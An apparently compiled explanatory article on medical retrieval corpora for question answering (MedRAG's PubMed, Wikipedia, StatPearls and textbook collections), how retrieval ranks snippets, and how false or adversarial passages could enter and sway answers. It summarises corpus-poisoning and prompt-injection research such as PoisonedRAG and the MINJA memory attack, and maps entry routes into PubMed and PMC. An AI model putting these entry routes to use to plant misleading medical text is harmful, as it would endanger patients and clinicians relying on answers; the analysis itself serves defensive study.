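# Medical retrieval corpora for question answering and their exposure to adversarial content

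## How a medical question is answered from a retrieval corpus

A medical retrieval corpus is a collection of medical texts, such as textbooks, clinical reference articles and research abstracts, that a program searches before a language model answers a question. The model receives short extracts from the collection along with the question and uses both to write its answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot relies on its training alone. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

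Developers took up RAG in medicine because language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and because their training stops at some date, while clinical guidelines and drug information keep changing. Searching a chosen set of texts can supply current information and gives readers sources to check the answer against. One such system is OpenEvidence, a US service for physicians, which the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* describes as RAG over curated sources with explicit citations. The company told NBC News that about 650,000 American physicians use it, and that they consulted it during nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).

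The same design may let anyone who can add text to the collection influence the answers. The extent of this exposure depends on what the collection contains, who can add to it, and how the search works.

### From corpus to answer

Before a system can answer a question such as "Which drug should a patient with a heart attack take first?", developers cut the corpus into snippets, because a whole textbook is too long to give to a model and too broad to match a specific question. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces MedRAG, a toolkit that follows the usual choices. It cuts textbooks into pieces of at most 1,000 characters, makes each paragraph of the clinical reference StatPearls a snippet with its headings attached, and keeps each abstract from the PubMed literature database whole. *Improving medical reasoning through retrieval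 and self-reflection with retrieval-augmented large language models* uses 128-word pieces that overlap by 32 words, so that a sentence near a cut is less likely to lose its context.

The developers then index the snippets, either by the words they contain or by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They do this in advance, so the system searches a snapshot, a copy of the source from one date. A falsehood or correction added to the source after that date reaches the system only when someone refreshes the copy.

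A program called the retriever ranks the snippets by how well they match the question and returns the k best matches, known as the top k. MedRAG returns 32 by default, out of 54.2 million in its combined corpus. The retriever uses only the question, even when the test is multiple choice, because people with real medical questions do not supply a list of possible answers. Some systems add a reranking step, in which a slower model reads the question and each candidate together and reorders the shortlist. The system with 128-word pieces takes ten snippets from each of four sources, reranks those forty, and keeps the top ten.

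Finally, the software places the top k retrieved documents before the question and sends both to the language model. MedRAG's prompt instructs the model to act as a medical expert, reason step by step and choose an option using "the relevant documents".

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check the top 16 passages retrieved for each of 200 questions. Only 22% of the passages supported any part of a statement that a correct answer had to contain, and the share was 15% for questions in the style of the US licensing examination. The answering models, GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B, did not reliably discard the irrelevant passages. Only 41 to 43% of the retrieved passages they cited were relevant. Both models are well behind current ones, which may choose better, but a stronger answering model would not change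 the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, because that depends on the retriever and the corpus.

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, write the whole process in one line:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

The language model F produces the answer y from the prompt instructions P, the question q and R(q, D), the top k snippets retrieved from the corpus D. The corpus affects the answer only through R, so a passage in D that is not retrieved in the top k has no effect on the answer to that question, however false it is.

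### Matching by words and matching by meaning

Lexical retrieval scores a snippet by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from each shared word. Rare words contribute more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long snippet scores lower than a short one with the same matches. The weight for rarity is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of snippets in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 1,000 snippets, a word found in 10 of them has a weight of about 4.6, and one found in 500 has a weight of about 0.7.

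Suppose the corpus holds these two snippets:

- A: "Early aspirin lowers mortality in acute myocardial infarction."
- B: "A panic attack can make the heart race."

Snippet A is relevant to the heart attack question, but it uses the medical term and shares no words with the question. Snippet B shares "heart" and "attack", so BM25 ranks it first. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) gives an everyday example of the same failure, in which BM25 finds no match between "automobile" and "vehicle".

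Dense retrieval compares embeddings instead. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and its training pushes texts with related meanings towards similar lists. A common similarity score is the inner product: multiply the two lists position by position and add the results. With invented embeddings of two numbers, where the first stands roughly for heart disease and the second for anxiety, the example looks like this:

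| Text | Embedding | Inner product with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | (0.9, 0.1) | |
| Snippet A | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 |
| Snippet B | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

Dense retrieval ranks A first. If k were 1, the model would receive text about aspirin under dense retrieval and about panic attacks under BM25. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a person could seldom name what any one of them means.

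BM25 and dense retrieval both score a passage by taking the inner product of its vector with the question's. *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* (2020) describes BM25 this way, using vectors with one position for every word in the vocabulary. Dense encoders compress the text into much shorter vectors. This compression lets them place "heart attack" near "myocardial infarction", but it also blurs distinctions that a specialist needs.

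Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained MedCPT, a dense retriever for biomedical text, on 255 million pairs of a PubMed search query and an article the user clicked. It uses one encoder for queries and another for articles. MedCPT can find relevant articles that share no words with the query, but a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. Jin and colleagues also concede that nobody can explain its individual scores as they can with BM25. For this reason, developers often merge the rankings of several retrievers. Xiong and colleagues tested BM25 combined with MedCPT, and a second combination that added Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, and SPECTER, a retriever for scientific papers that compares embeddings by distance instead of inner product.

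None of these scores measures whether a snippet is true. Two snippets that recommend different doses of the same drug in otherwise identical wording will score almost alike. Any protection against a false snippet has to come either before the search, from controls on what enters the corpus, or after it, from a filter or the model's own judgement.

### Adversarial passages and other bad text

An adversarial passage is text that someone has written or altered to be retrieved and to distort the answer. Most often it presents a false claim as evidence. It can also contain an instruction to the model, which Tran and colleagues class as indirect prompt injection. Placing such a passage in a corpus is called insertion or corpus poisoning.

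Plenty of misleading text in medical collections is not adversarial. Honest errors, such as a misprinted dose or a trial that later work failed to confirm, were not written to rank highly for a chosen question. An outdated text may have been correct when it was published. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, for example, lists Project Gutenberg's pre-1919 books as a stable source because nobody can now corrupt them, although they may contain obsolete medicine. A fabricated clinical trial is harder to classify. Its author means to deceive, but the usual targets are editors and readers, and whether a retriever picks up the paper is incidental.

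False text in a training set changes the model itself, which false text in a retrieval corpus does not. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*), found that replacing 0.001% of training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from) with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, while their scores on standard benchmarks matched those of clean models. Deleting a false passage from the searchable copy of a corpus removes it from later searches, but a poisoned model contains no passage to delete.

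The language model cannot detect these differences in origin, because an honest misprint and a planted one may reach it as the same words and do the same damage. Intent matters before that point, because a person who wants a false claim to reach patients can choose the source with the weakest checks and word the text so that the search is likely to retrieve it.

### Three steps to a changed answer

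For an adversarial passage to do harm it must enter the corpus, the retriever must return it, and it must change what the model answers. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early and influential study of such attacks, formalise the last two. Their "retrieval condition" requires the passage to be among the top k for the target question. Their "generation condition" requires the model to give the attacker's chosen answer when it has the passage as context. Their attacker can insert texts from the outset, so entry is an assumption of the study. Putting entry back in gives

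P(harm) = P(enter) × P(retrieved, given entry) × P(answer changed, given retrieval)

for a given question and a given attempt. The product of P(enter) and P(retrieved, given entry) is the exposure: the chance that an adversarial passage is in the corpus and reaches the model. Different kinds of evidence inform each factor.

| Factor | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| P(enter) | Documents on how a source accepts, reviews and removes text; observed cases of false material in it |
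| P(retrieved, given entry) | Insertion experiments, in which researchers add passages to a copy of a corpus and count how often they reach the top k |
| P(answer changed, given retrieval) | Tests that hand a model false passages and compare its answers with and without them |

Benchmarks on uncontaminated text measure how much a corpus adds to accuracy when nobody is attacking it. This is the benefit to weigh against the risk, but the benchmarks don't measure any of the three factors. Tests of safeguards can provide evidence about any of them, depending on where the safeguard acts.

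Because the factors multiply, a high value for one does not mean the overall probability is high. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to plant a passage succeeds once in a thousand tries, that the retriever returns the passage for 80% of the targeted questions, and that it then changes half the answers. The chance of harm is 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4 in 10,000, but an insertion experiment alone would show only the 80%. Published figures also measure different factors. A retrieval success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the inserted passage reaches the top k, estimates only the middle factor. The attack success rate that Zou and colleagues report, the share of target questions that receive the attacker's answer, combines retrieval and the change of answer, with P(enter) fixed at 1.

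Of the three, P(enter) has been measured the least. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 42 of 64 attack papers as working mainly by poisoning the knowledge source before retrieval, but only 4 of 56 defence papers as acting mainly at that stage. The attack papers have not settled how easily false text gets in. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) notes that attack studies commonly assume the attacker can already write to part of the source. *ToxicRAG* (2026) explicitly assumes that the attacker may append one document per target question, and does not evaluate whether any real deployment would allow this.

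Multiplying the factors can hide the fact that they depend on one another. P(retrieved, given entry) should describe passages that would actually get into the corpus. Wording that suits a retriever may look odd to an editor, and a passage polished enough to pass review may rank lower. An experiment that inserts text directly into a copy of PubMed skips journal review, so its retrieval rate may not apply to passages that would pass it.

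### Reading a corpus and writing to it

Discussions of this risk often call a corpus "open", which can mean that people have read access (they can see what it contains) or write access (they can add or change text in it). *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) links each kind of access to a different threat: an outsider who can only query a system may be able to extract private content from the corpus, while poisoning requires write access.

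Anyone can read PubMed free of charge, but that does not show who can add an abstract to it. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who inserted passages into medical corpora in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, defend the realism of their attack by arguing that because PubMed is publicly accessible, an attacker could potentially inject text into it. That conclusion does not follow. An attacker may still find a way in, for instance through a journal with lax review, but showing that requires evidence about journals and indexing. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) uses "open" to mean that more than one party can write to the collection, which is the sense that matters for poisoning.

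Read access and write access to a corpus can exist separately. Almost anyone can both read and edit Wikipedia. A hospital's internal protocols may be invisible to outsiders while many employees can edit them, and Zou and colleagues count an enterprise insider among their possible attackers. Their attacker can write to the database but cannot read it, which Tran and colleagues call "insert-only access".

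Read access still helps an attacker get a passage retrieved. Someone who can download both the corpus and the retriever can see which texts a new passage would compete with and estimate how it would rank. This can raise P(retrieved, given entry), the probability that a passage is retrieved once it is in the corpus, but it doesn't change P(enter), the probability that it gets in. Write access affects P(enter), which depends mainly on the admission check, meaning any review a text must pass before it enters a source or the source's searchable copy. A source that many people can edit can still have a demanding check if editors inspect and reverse changes quickly.

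The searchable copy needs its own protection. *TriShieldRAG* points out that a search library such as FAISS, which stores and compares embeddings, does not track who owns a document or who may add one. The surrounding system has to enforce ownership and permissions. Careful review of a source gives little assurance if the people who run the copy let other text into it.

In newer systems that Tran and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model searches repeatedly, uses other software tools and saves notes to a memory that later searches can draw on. They cite an attack called MINJA, in which an outsider who can only ask questions plants records in such a memory, because the system saves notes from the exchange.

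## What the common corpora contain

Medical RAG systems tend to draw on the same few sources. Kim and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on medical RAG from June 2023 to August 2025, then built a test corpus from widely used sources: PubMed, Wikipedia, StatPearls, medical textbooks and clinical guidelines. MedCPT was the most common retriever in the reviewed papers, at 28%. It was trained on PubMed searches, so PubMed often influences both what a system searches and how. Xiong and colleagues add that many studies use PubMed as their only corpus.

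MedRAG packages PubMed, Wikipedia, StatPearls and a set of textbooks so that other researchers can search the same text. It merges all four into a corpus called MedCorp. In the table below, lengths are averages in tokens, and the last column gives each source's share of MedCorp's snippets.

| Corpus | Documents | Snippets | Length | What one snippet is | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 18 books | 125,847 | 182 | Up to 1,000 characters of a book, labelled with the book's name | 0.23% |
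| StatPearls | 9,330 articles | 301,202 | 119 | One paragraph, with the article's title and headings | 0.56% |
| PubMed | 23.9 million abstracts | 23,898,701 | 296 | The title and abstract of one paper | 44.06% |
| Wikipedia | 6.5 million articles | 29,913,202 | 162 | Up to 1,000 characters of an article, with its title | 55.15% |
| MedCorp | 30.4 million | 54,238,952 | 221 | Any of the above | 100% |

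Xiong and colleagues report the size of MedCorp as 54.2 million snippets in one table of their paper and 65.3 million in another. The smaller number is almost certainly right, because both tables list the same sizes for the four parts, which add up to 54.2 million. Later documents also use the smaller number, including the toolkit's December 2024 README (reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *MedRAG Toolkit*) and Sayed and Schuldt's 2025 survey of medical leaderboards, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*.

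### Textbooks

The Textbooks corpus began as a companion to MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Jin, Pan and colleagues (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020) chose 18 English books that American students commonly use to prepare. They converted the PDFs to text by optical character recognition and corrected misspellings. Spelling correction would not catch a misread digit, so a dose or laboratory value in the corpus could differ from the printed page even if no one had tampered with it.

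The file names in MedRAG's *textbooks* corpus identify the books, which cover basic science (Gray on anatomy, Alberts on cell biology, Janeway on immunology) and clinical practice (Harrison on internal medicine, Schwartz on surgery, Williams on obstetrics). The corpus also includes two First Aid review books and Pathoma, a pathology course, because students revise from them. Harrison accounts for about a quarter of the collection by file size, and Harrison, Schwartz and Adams's neurology textbook together make up nearly half. Dermatology, ophthalmology, radiology and emergency medicine have no volume of their own, so the corpus covers them only through the other books.

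The file names don't give editions, except for DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. But Jin, Pan and colleagues released the MedQA paper in September 2020, so the books are probably all more than six years old.

This corpus suits questions with settled answers, such as those on anatomy, disease mechanisms and classic presentations. For example, one MedQA question is about the most likely cause of painful urination in a young man with white cells in his urine and a negative culture. According to a passage in Harrison, men with chlamydia often have these results, which is enough to answer the question.

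Other questions need more than one passage. To answer another MedQA question, a model must identify what is associated with the cause of a 57-year-old man's weakness in one arm and leg. One part of Harrison describes the disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and another links its inherited form to mutations in the gene SOD1. If the two parts fall in different snippets, the retriever has to find both. MedRAG's retriever searches without the answer options, so it has little in the question to match with a passage about SOD1.

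Two physicians checked a sample of 100 US questions against the English textbooks and found enough evidence to answer 88% of them. The figure was 100% for the mainland Chinese questions, which had their own collection of 33 official textbooks. MedRAG uses only the English textbooks. A retriever may find much less in the books than a physician can. When Kim and colleagues searched their much larger five-source corpus with exam-style questions from a different set, the top 16 passages supported only 26% of the statements a correct answer had to contain.

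A Textbooks snippet can also be hard to interpret without the rest of its page. One example in the README, from Harrison, opens with what looks like a figure legend listing the signs of a brainstem lesion and the nerves responsible, then runs straight into a sentence about disease of the vertebral artery. Its only label is "InternalMed_Harrison", with no chapter or page, so a reader who wants to check the claim has to search the whole book.

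### StatPearls

StatPearls is a reference work for clinicians and people preparing for medical board examinations. Its articles share a format that, according to Kim and colleagues, runs from epidemiology and pathophysiology to clinical presentation and management. Xiong and colleagues compare StatPearls to UpToDate, a clinical reference that MedCorp does not include.

MedRAG took the 9,330 articles publicly available through NCBI Bookshelf, an online library run by a US government agency, and split them into about 32 snippets each. BM25 searches a snippet's title and headings along with its text, so a paragraph on treatment can match a question about a disease even if the paragraph never names the disease. Textbooks snippets don't get this benefit, because a book's title gives little information about a passage's topic.

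The articles are best suited to questions about how to recognise and manage a particular condition. They summarise research, so a question about one trial's findings usually requires PubMed. A condition without its own article may be mentioned only in passing.

StatPearls does not allow others to redistribute its text. MedRAG therefore publishes only the code for splitting the articles into passages, and each user downloads the source file from Bookshelf. MedRAG supplies precomputed embeddings for the other three sources but not for the StatPearls articles, because those articles change frequently. As a result, two research groups that both report using MedRAG's StatPearls corpus may have searched different text.

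### PubMed

PubMed is a database of records for biomedical papers, and the records for recent papers usually include an abstract. MedRAG selected the records with valid titles and abstracts, which were 23.9 million out of more than 36 million. That is nearly every abstract in PubMed, which had 24.6 million records with abstracts in 2023, according to LIMSWiki, a wiki on laboratory informatics. Most of the records MedRAG left out have no abstract to search, including many letters, editorials and older papers.

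PubMed extends well beyond clinical medicine. One question in PubMedQA, a question set built from PubMed abstracts, is whether mitochondria play a role in reshaping the leaves of the lace plant during programmed cell death. An abstract often contains enough to answer such a research question because it states the study's main finding.

Abstracts are less suitable for a patient's practical question. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o with retrieval "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?", it answered 400 mg. The retrieved studies had used 400 mg as their standard single dose but were not designed to find the safest amount, so the answer could be wrong even if every retrieved abstract was accurate.

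MedRAG's copy of PubMed also lacks the body of each paper. An abstract may report that a drug reduced deaths and leave out the full dosing schedule, the reasons for excluding some patients and the table of side effects. According to LIMSWiki, 26.8 million PubMed records linked to a full-text version in 2023, and 10.9 million of those articles were free to read. Xiong and colleagues suggest the full-text articles in PubMed Central, a free archive, as a possible addition to their toolkit.

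### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the largest part of MedCorp and the only part that is not specifically biomedical. Xiong and colleagues included it to test whether a general encyclopedia would help with medical questions. For MedRAG, they split the articles into pieces of at most 1,000 characters, an average of four to five per article, and kept the article's title with each piece. These pieces can define medical terms in plain language or explain background that a specialist text leaves unexplained.

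About half of MedCorp is probably not about medicine, because it includes Wikipedia, most of which has no bearing on the subject. MedWiki, a subset of Wikipedia that researchers selected to help answer medical examination questions, contains 4.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, according to its Hugging Face description. If those articles are of average length, they would supply about 1.3 million of MedRAG's 29.9 million Wikipedia snippets, and the other 28.6 million would make up 53% of MedCorp. This estimate is rough, since a selection based on examination questions will miss some medical articles and include some irrelevant ones.

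Irrelevant articles can reach the model. When Kim and colleagues asked "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", their retriever returned text about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama-3.1 then described the fictional character instead of answering the question. The retrieved text almost certainly came from Wikipedia, the only general source in their corpus.

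### The balance of sources in MedCorp

PubMed and Wikipedia together hold 99.2% of MedCorp's snippets. For every Textbooks snippet, there are about 190 PubMed abstracts and 238 Wikipedia snippets. PubMed's snippets are longer, so it holds about 59% of the tokens, compared with Wikipedia's 40%.

The mix of sources retrieved for a model differs from the mix in the corpus. Xiong and colleagues examined the sources of the top 64 snippets retrieved from MedCorp for the questions in MIRAGE, the set of 7,663 medical questions they compiled to test their toolkit. Wikipedia generally made up a smaller share of the results than of the corpus. Results for examination questions came more heavily from Textbooks and StatPearls, and results for research questions from PubMed. The share of Textbooks was highest for the US licensing questions, for which Jin, Pan and colleagues had originally chosen the books.

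A source's size is therefore a poor guide to exposure. The Textbooks corpus supplies only one snippet in 431, but a false passage in it could rank highly in retrieval for an examination question, whereas one in a Wikipedia article about a film would rarely matter to a medical question.

### How old the copies are

MedRAG last updated all four packages on Hugging Face in February 2024, but the text inside them is older. A question set on Hugging Face lists PubMed snippets with identifiers such as "pubmed23n1017_19823". The prefix "pubmed23n" matches the file names in the National Library of Medicine's 2023 set of PubMed records. The library issues a complete set every December, followed by daily files of new, revised and deleted records, according to a dataset description on Hugging Face. The 2023 set would therefore have come out in December 2022. If MedRAG used that set without the later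 updates, its PubMed copy is now four years old.

PubMed had passed 40 million records by March 2025, so MedRAG's 23.9 million abstracts equal about 60% of that total. Most of the gap comes from records without abstracts, and the rest comes from the age of MedRAG's copy. PubMed gained nearly a million records a year in the 2010s, and even at that pace it would have added about 4 million since December 2022, though not all of them have abstracts. A drug first approved in 2024 might appear in MedRAG's copy only through its early trials.

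Researchers still use these counts, and probably the same files. Kim and colleagues (2025) list 23.9 million PubMed articles, 301,200 StatPearls passages and 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, all matching MedRAG's figures. The file listing for MedRAG's *pubmed* shows no change to the snippets in more than two years.

The age of the Wikipedia copy is less clear. It comes from a processed version on Hugging Face, and MedRAG doesn't state the date of the text, which can be no later than February 2024. The copy has 6.5 million articles. A newer English dataset from Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial arm of the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, has 7.6 million, although the two may not count articles in the same way.

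MedRAG's packaged files are frozen, so a false claim that was in a source when MedRAG copied it stays in the corpus even after the source corrects or deletes it. The library's daily files can remove a record only from copies whose operators apply them. Each new installation of StatPearls, by contrast, starts from a fresh download, so it includes recent corrections as well as recent errors.

### Newer corpora

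Some newer collections use the same sources. *MRAG* (Zhu, 2026) introduces a benchmark with tasks in English and Chinese, and its corpus combines Wikipedia and PubMed. Anyone assessing its exposure to adversarial content would have to consider the same two routes of entry as for 99% of MedCorp, regardless of differences in date and in how Zhu split the text.

MIRIAD contains pairs of questions and answers, whereas MedRAG returns abstracts or paragraphs. Qdrant, a company whose search software the project used, says MIRIAD has 5,821,948 pairs covering 56 medical topics, each linked to a source passage and the paper it came from. A search can therefore match a user's question with a similar one and return a direct answer. In tests reported by Qdrant, this raised accuracy by up to 6.7% over searching unstructured text from the same papers.

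A person or program has to turn each passage into a question-and-answer pair, and a mistake at that stage would put a false statement in the corpus even if the paper was correct. Each pair links back to its source, so someone who follows the link could find the mistake.

Clinical guidelines are recommendations from a medical society or public body on how to diagnose and treat a condition, so they address a clinician's question more directly than a single study does. MedCorp may already include guidelines that appear in journals, but only as abstracts, which often omit the individual recommendations. Kim and colleagues' corpus adds guidelines to MedRAG's four sources.

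### A small corpus for cardiology

Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 123 documents for *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*. Fourteen are textbooks, mostly companion volumes to *Braunwald's Heart Disease*, a standard work in the field. The other 109 are guidelines and expert consensus papers from the American College of Cardiology and the European Society of Cardiology, dated 2012 to 2024.

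The researchers split the documents into snippets of up to 500 tokens with a 20% overlap, so their snippets are more than twice as long as MedCorp's average. The system retrieves at most 15 snippets per question, or up to 7,500 tokens, which is close to the total of about 7,100 in MedRAG's default 32 snippets. In the cardiology system, however, all of this text comes from documents that the researchers picked by name.

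Such a corpus can be used to answer questions about which treatment a cardiology society recommends for a given patient. It has no general collection of research papers for questions the guidelines don't address, and it contains little on problems outside the heart and circulation. All 14 models in the study scored higher with the corpus than without it, nine of them by a statistically significant margin. However, the test suited the corpus well, because the American College of Cardiology produced both the questions and many of the documents.

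A corpus can be out of date even when every document in it was individually chosen. A collection that spans 12 years of guidelines may include recommendations that later ones have replaced, and Tarabanis and colleagues describe no step for marking or removing them. An old recommendation and its replacement would use much the same vocabulary, so a retriever could easily return both.

A cardiologist could read through the titles of 123 documents and remove the superseded ones. MedCorp has 30.4 million documents, too many for any team to review this way, so its users depend on whatever checks PubMed, Wikipedia, StatPearls and the textbook publishers applied before MedRAG copied their content.

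## How text enters each corpus and who checks it

The sources in MedCorp differ widely in how they check text before publishing it. A change to a Wikipedia article normally appears as soon as someone saves it. A research abstract usually reaches PubMed only after a journal has accepted the paper and the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which runs PubMed, has accepted the journal. Text can also enter later, without going through the source's checks, when someone builds, hosts or updates the copy that a medical system searches.

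### The three databases behind PubMed

To get their work into PubMed, publishers must apply to one of three databases that supply its records, rather than to PubMed itself, according to the National Library of Medicine's *About NLM's Literature Databases*. MEDLINE holds citations and abstracts from journals, PubMed Central (PMC) holds full journal articles, and Bookshelf holds books and similar documents. All three are meant for peer-reviewed work.

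*Exploring PubMed as a reliable resource for scholarly communications services* (Williamson and Minter, 2019) found that MEDLINE accounted for 91% of PubMed's records in 2017, including those still waiting for indexing. Its share had fallen from 96% in 2008 because PMC was taking in more articles from journals outside MEDLINE. Bookshelf supplied about 1% of the records. Another 4% belonged to none of these groups, and some of those were new submissions that NLM staff had not yet reviewed.

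### How a journal gets into MEDLINE

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) document *MEDLINE Application and Evaluation Process* requires a journal to have published for at least 12 months and to have at least 40 peer-reviewed articles before it applies. NLM also expects the publisher to have a two-year record of good scholarly publishing, with some exceptions for experienced teams. Staff first screen the application and reject journals with widespread problems in scientific rigour, editing, authorship or ethics. The rest go on to a scientific quality review.

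The National Library of Medicine (NLM) uses at least two outside consultants to review each journal for MEDLINE, usually a scientist or physician and a medical librarian, according to its *Journal Selection for MEDLINE*. They generally read articles from the last two years and make a recommendation, which NLM considers before it decides. Until 2025 a standing committee of 15 scientists, physicians and medical librarians took part in the review, and older descriptions of MEDLINE still mention it.

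NLM announced the new process in *Modernizing Journal Selection at the National Library of Medicine* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2025) as part of an effort to improve transparency and efficiency. In *MEDLINE* (2025), the blogger eagledawg compared NLM's old and new descriptions of the process and found the new one less open because it doesn't name who makes the final decision, a role the old description gave to the NLM director.

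Most journals that apply to MEDLINE do not meet its scientific standard. The yearly counts in the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE Journal Selection Statistics* add up to 5,547 applications between October 2011 and September 2025, of which 728, or 13%, met the standard. In the last of those years only 11 of 145 did, but NLM was changing its process at the time, so the low figure is weak evidence about how strict the consultants are. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how many false papers the accepted journals print.

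The consultants judge the journal as a whole, based on articles already in print. They may ask whether the articles describe methods fully enough for someone to repeat an experiment, or whether the conclusions follow from the data. Once NLM accepts the journal, the company that prepares the journal's data files receives a private account for uploading new citations. Exon Publications, a small academic publisher, tells authors that indexing is then automatic for every article in the journal. *The NCBI Handbook* (2013) describes a workflow in which new records usually became public the next day, and NLM staff verified the bibliographic details and added subject headings afterwards.

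For most abstracts in PubMed, only the journal has checked the article's science. NLM's review of the journal makes a proper check more likely, but NLM does not repeat the check itself.

The text of a record can also change after it enters PubMed. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, publishers can edit their citation data at any time through an online system, and the library makes them responsible for correcting errors in abstracts. Publishers and their data suppliers therefore have direct write access to PubMed. In principle, a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could alter an abstract years after it passed peer review.

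The National Library of Medicine (NLM) continues to monitor journals after accepting them. Its *MEDLINE Policies* require a journal to report a change of owner, publisher or editorial policy, and significant changes to its editorial board. NLM can re-evaluate a journal after such a change, or when the publisher leaves problems with articles unresolved. It stops processing new content from the journal during the review, which typically takes 7 to 10 months. If the journal fails, NLM takes no more of its articles but keeps those it has already indexed.

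### PubMed Central and articles that arrive singly

PMC's requirements for journals are similar to MEDLINE's but a little lower. A journal needs 25 peer-reviewed articles instead of 40, and the National Library of Medicine's *PMC Application and Evaluation Process* doesn't list MEDLINE's minimum of 12 months in print, although PMC also expects the publisher to have a two-year record. At least two consultants review the journal, as for MEDLINE, but journals already in MEDLINE generally skip this step, according to the library's *Journal Selection for PMC*. PMC also tests about 25 sample articles, but only for file quality.

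Once PMC accepts a journal, it sends citations for the journal's articles to PubMed, where they usually appear within 24 hours, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Policies*. A journal outside MEDLINE can generally also deposit articles from the two years before it was accepted.

The online journal Cureus shows how quick this route can be. Cureus' *How can I submit an article to your online medical journal?* gives a median of 26 days to publication, and Cureus tells prospective reviewers that articles reach PMC about six weeks after that, or about ten weeks in total. According to Cureus' *Peer Review*, the journal invites six reviewers from a panel of editorial board members, volunteers and past authors, then three more every two days to keep the process moving. It excludes reviewers who share an affiliation with an author, and its editors reject reviews that lack constructive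 feedback.

Some articles enter PMC without the rest of their journal. Funders such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) require researchers to deposit papers from research they fund, and researchers can do this even if NLM has never reviewed the journal. Critics have called this the "PMC backdoor". Williamson and Minter found that 85% of these author manuscripts came from MEDLINE journals. The manuscripts have also passed peer review, and Williamson and Minter count the funding as a major form of quality assurance. That assurance is limited because funders choose proposals before there are any results to check.

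The remaining concern is journals that claim to peer-review articles but do little actual review. Kwon, in *Academics Raise Concerns About Predatory Journals on PubMed*, reported that some researchers wanted more scrutiny of such journals than NLM's procedures provide. Williamson and Minter did not count these journals because the best-known list of suspect publishers is disputed, but they cite an earlier assessment that found fewer articles from listed publishers in PMC and PubMed than in Scopus or Google Scholar.

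Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, are the one large exception to PubMed's rule of taking peer-reviewed work. Since January 2023, the National Library of Medicine (NLM) has added preprints from bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv and Research Square that acknowledge direct NIH support or have an NIH-affiliated author. NLM's *NIH Preprint Pilot* describes a weekly process in which NLM searches the text for acknowledgements of NIH support, uses an NIH tool to find affiliated authors, and creates records from the servers' own data. Each server must publish a screening policy, but screening is much lighter than peer review. PubMed marks every such record as a preprint.

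MedRAG's copy of PubMed probably contains few preprints. If it uses the December 2022 records, it predates the pilot's expansion, and the first phase had added only about 3,300 preprints, all on COVID-19. A newer copy would contain many more.

### Retracted papers stay in the database

When a journal publishes a retraction notice, NLM links the notice to the original citation and marks the original as a retracted publication, but leaves the text in place. PMC keeps the full article online, prominently marked as retracted, and hides articles only occasionally, when a court order or a breach of patient privacy requires it. NLM relies on the journal to publish the notice, so a false paper stays unmarked if an unreliable journal never retracts it.

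PubMed's website shows these labels, but a language model may not see them, because MedRAG's PubMed snippets consist of a title and an abstract, and NLM records the retraction in a separate field. Unless the publisher has also changed the title or abstract, the model receives a retracted finding in the same form as a sound one. The same applies to the preprint label. A developer can keep those fields and use them to exclude records, but the frozen copy would still lack any retraction made after its date. Later papers often cite a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction, so its claim can also remain in their abstracts.

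### StatPearls and Bookshelf

StatPearls is a commercial publisher of medical education. Its *About Us* page credits more than 8,000 authors and editors, whom it describes as specialty and subspecialty experts, with nearly 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. It doesn't give separate counts of authors and editors, a minimum qualification for authors, or the number of reviewers per article, so an outsider can't tell from the page how hard it would be for an unqualified or dishonest person to contribute.

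StatPearls calls its material continuously updated, and STAT!Ref, which sells access to it, describes the updates as daily in its own *Content is King*. Both descriptions are about the whole collection. StatPearls' *Content Is King* lists 9,193 articles, so even if StatPearls revised ten a day, it would revise each article only about once every two and a half years on average.

The free copy that MedRAG uses passes through Bookshelf, where a scientific evaluator reviews a proposed title and the publisher then has to supply files that meet technical standards. The National Library of Medicine's *Content Selection for Bookshelf* lists factors that evaluators may consider, such as whether the content is accurate and unbiased, whether the authors have suitable credentials, and whether a clinical resource has an appropriate schedule for reviewing its information. An archived 2019 version of NCBI's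 *Copyright and Permissions* adds that each new edition of a book needs a new review.

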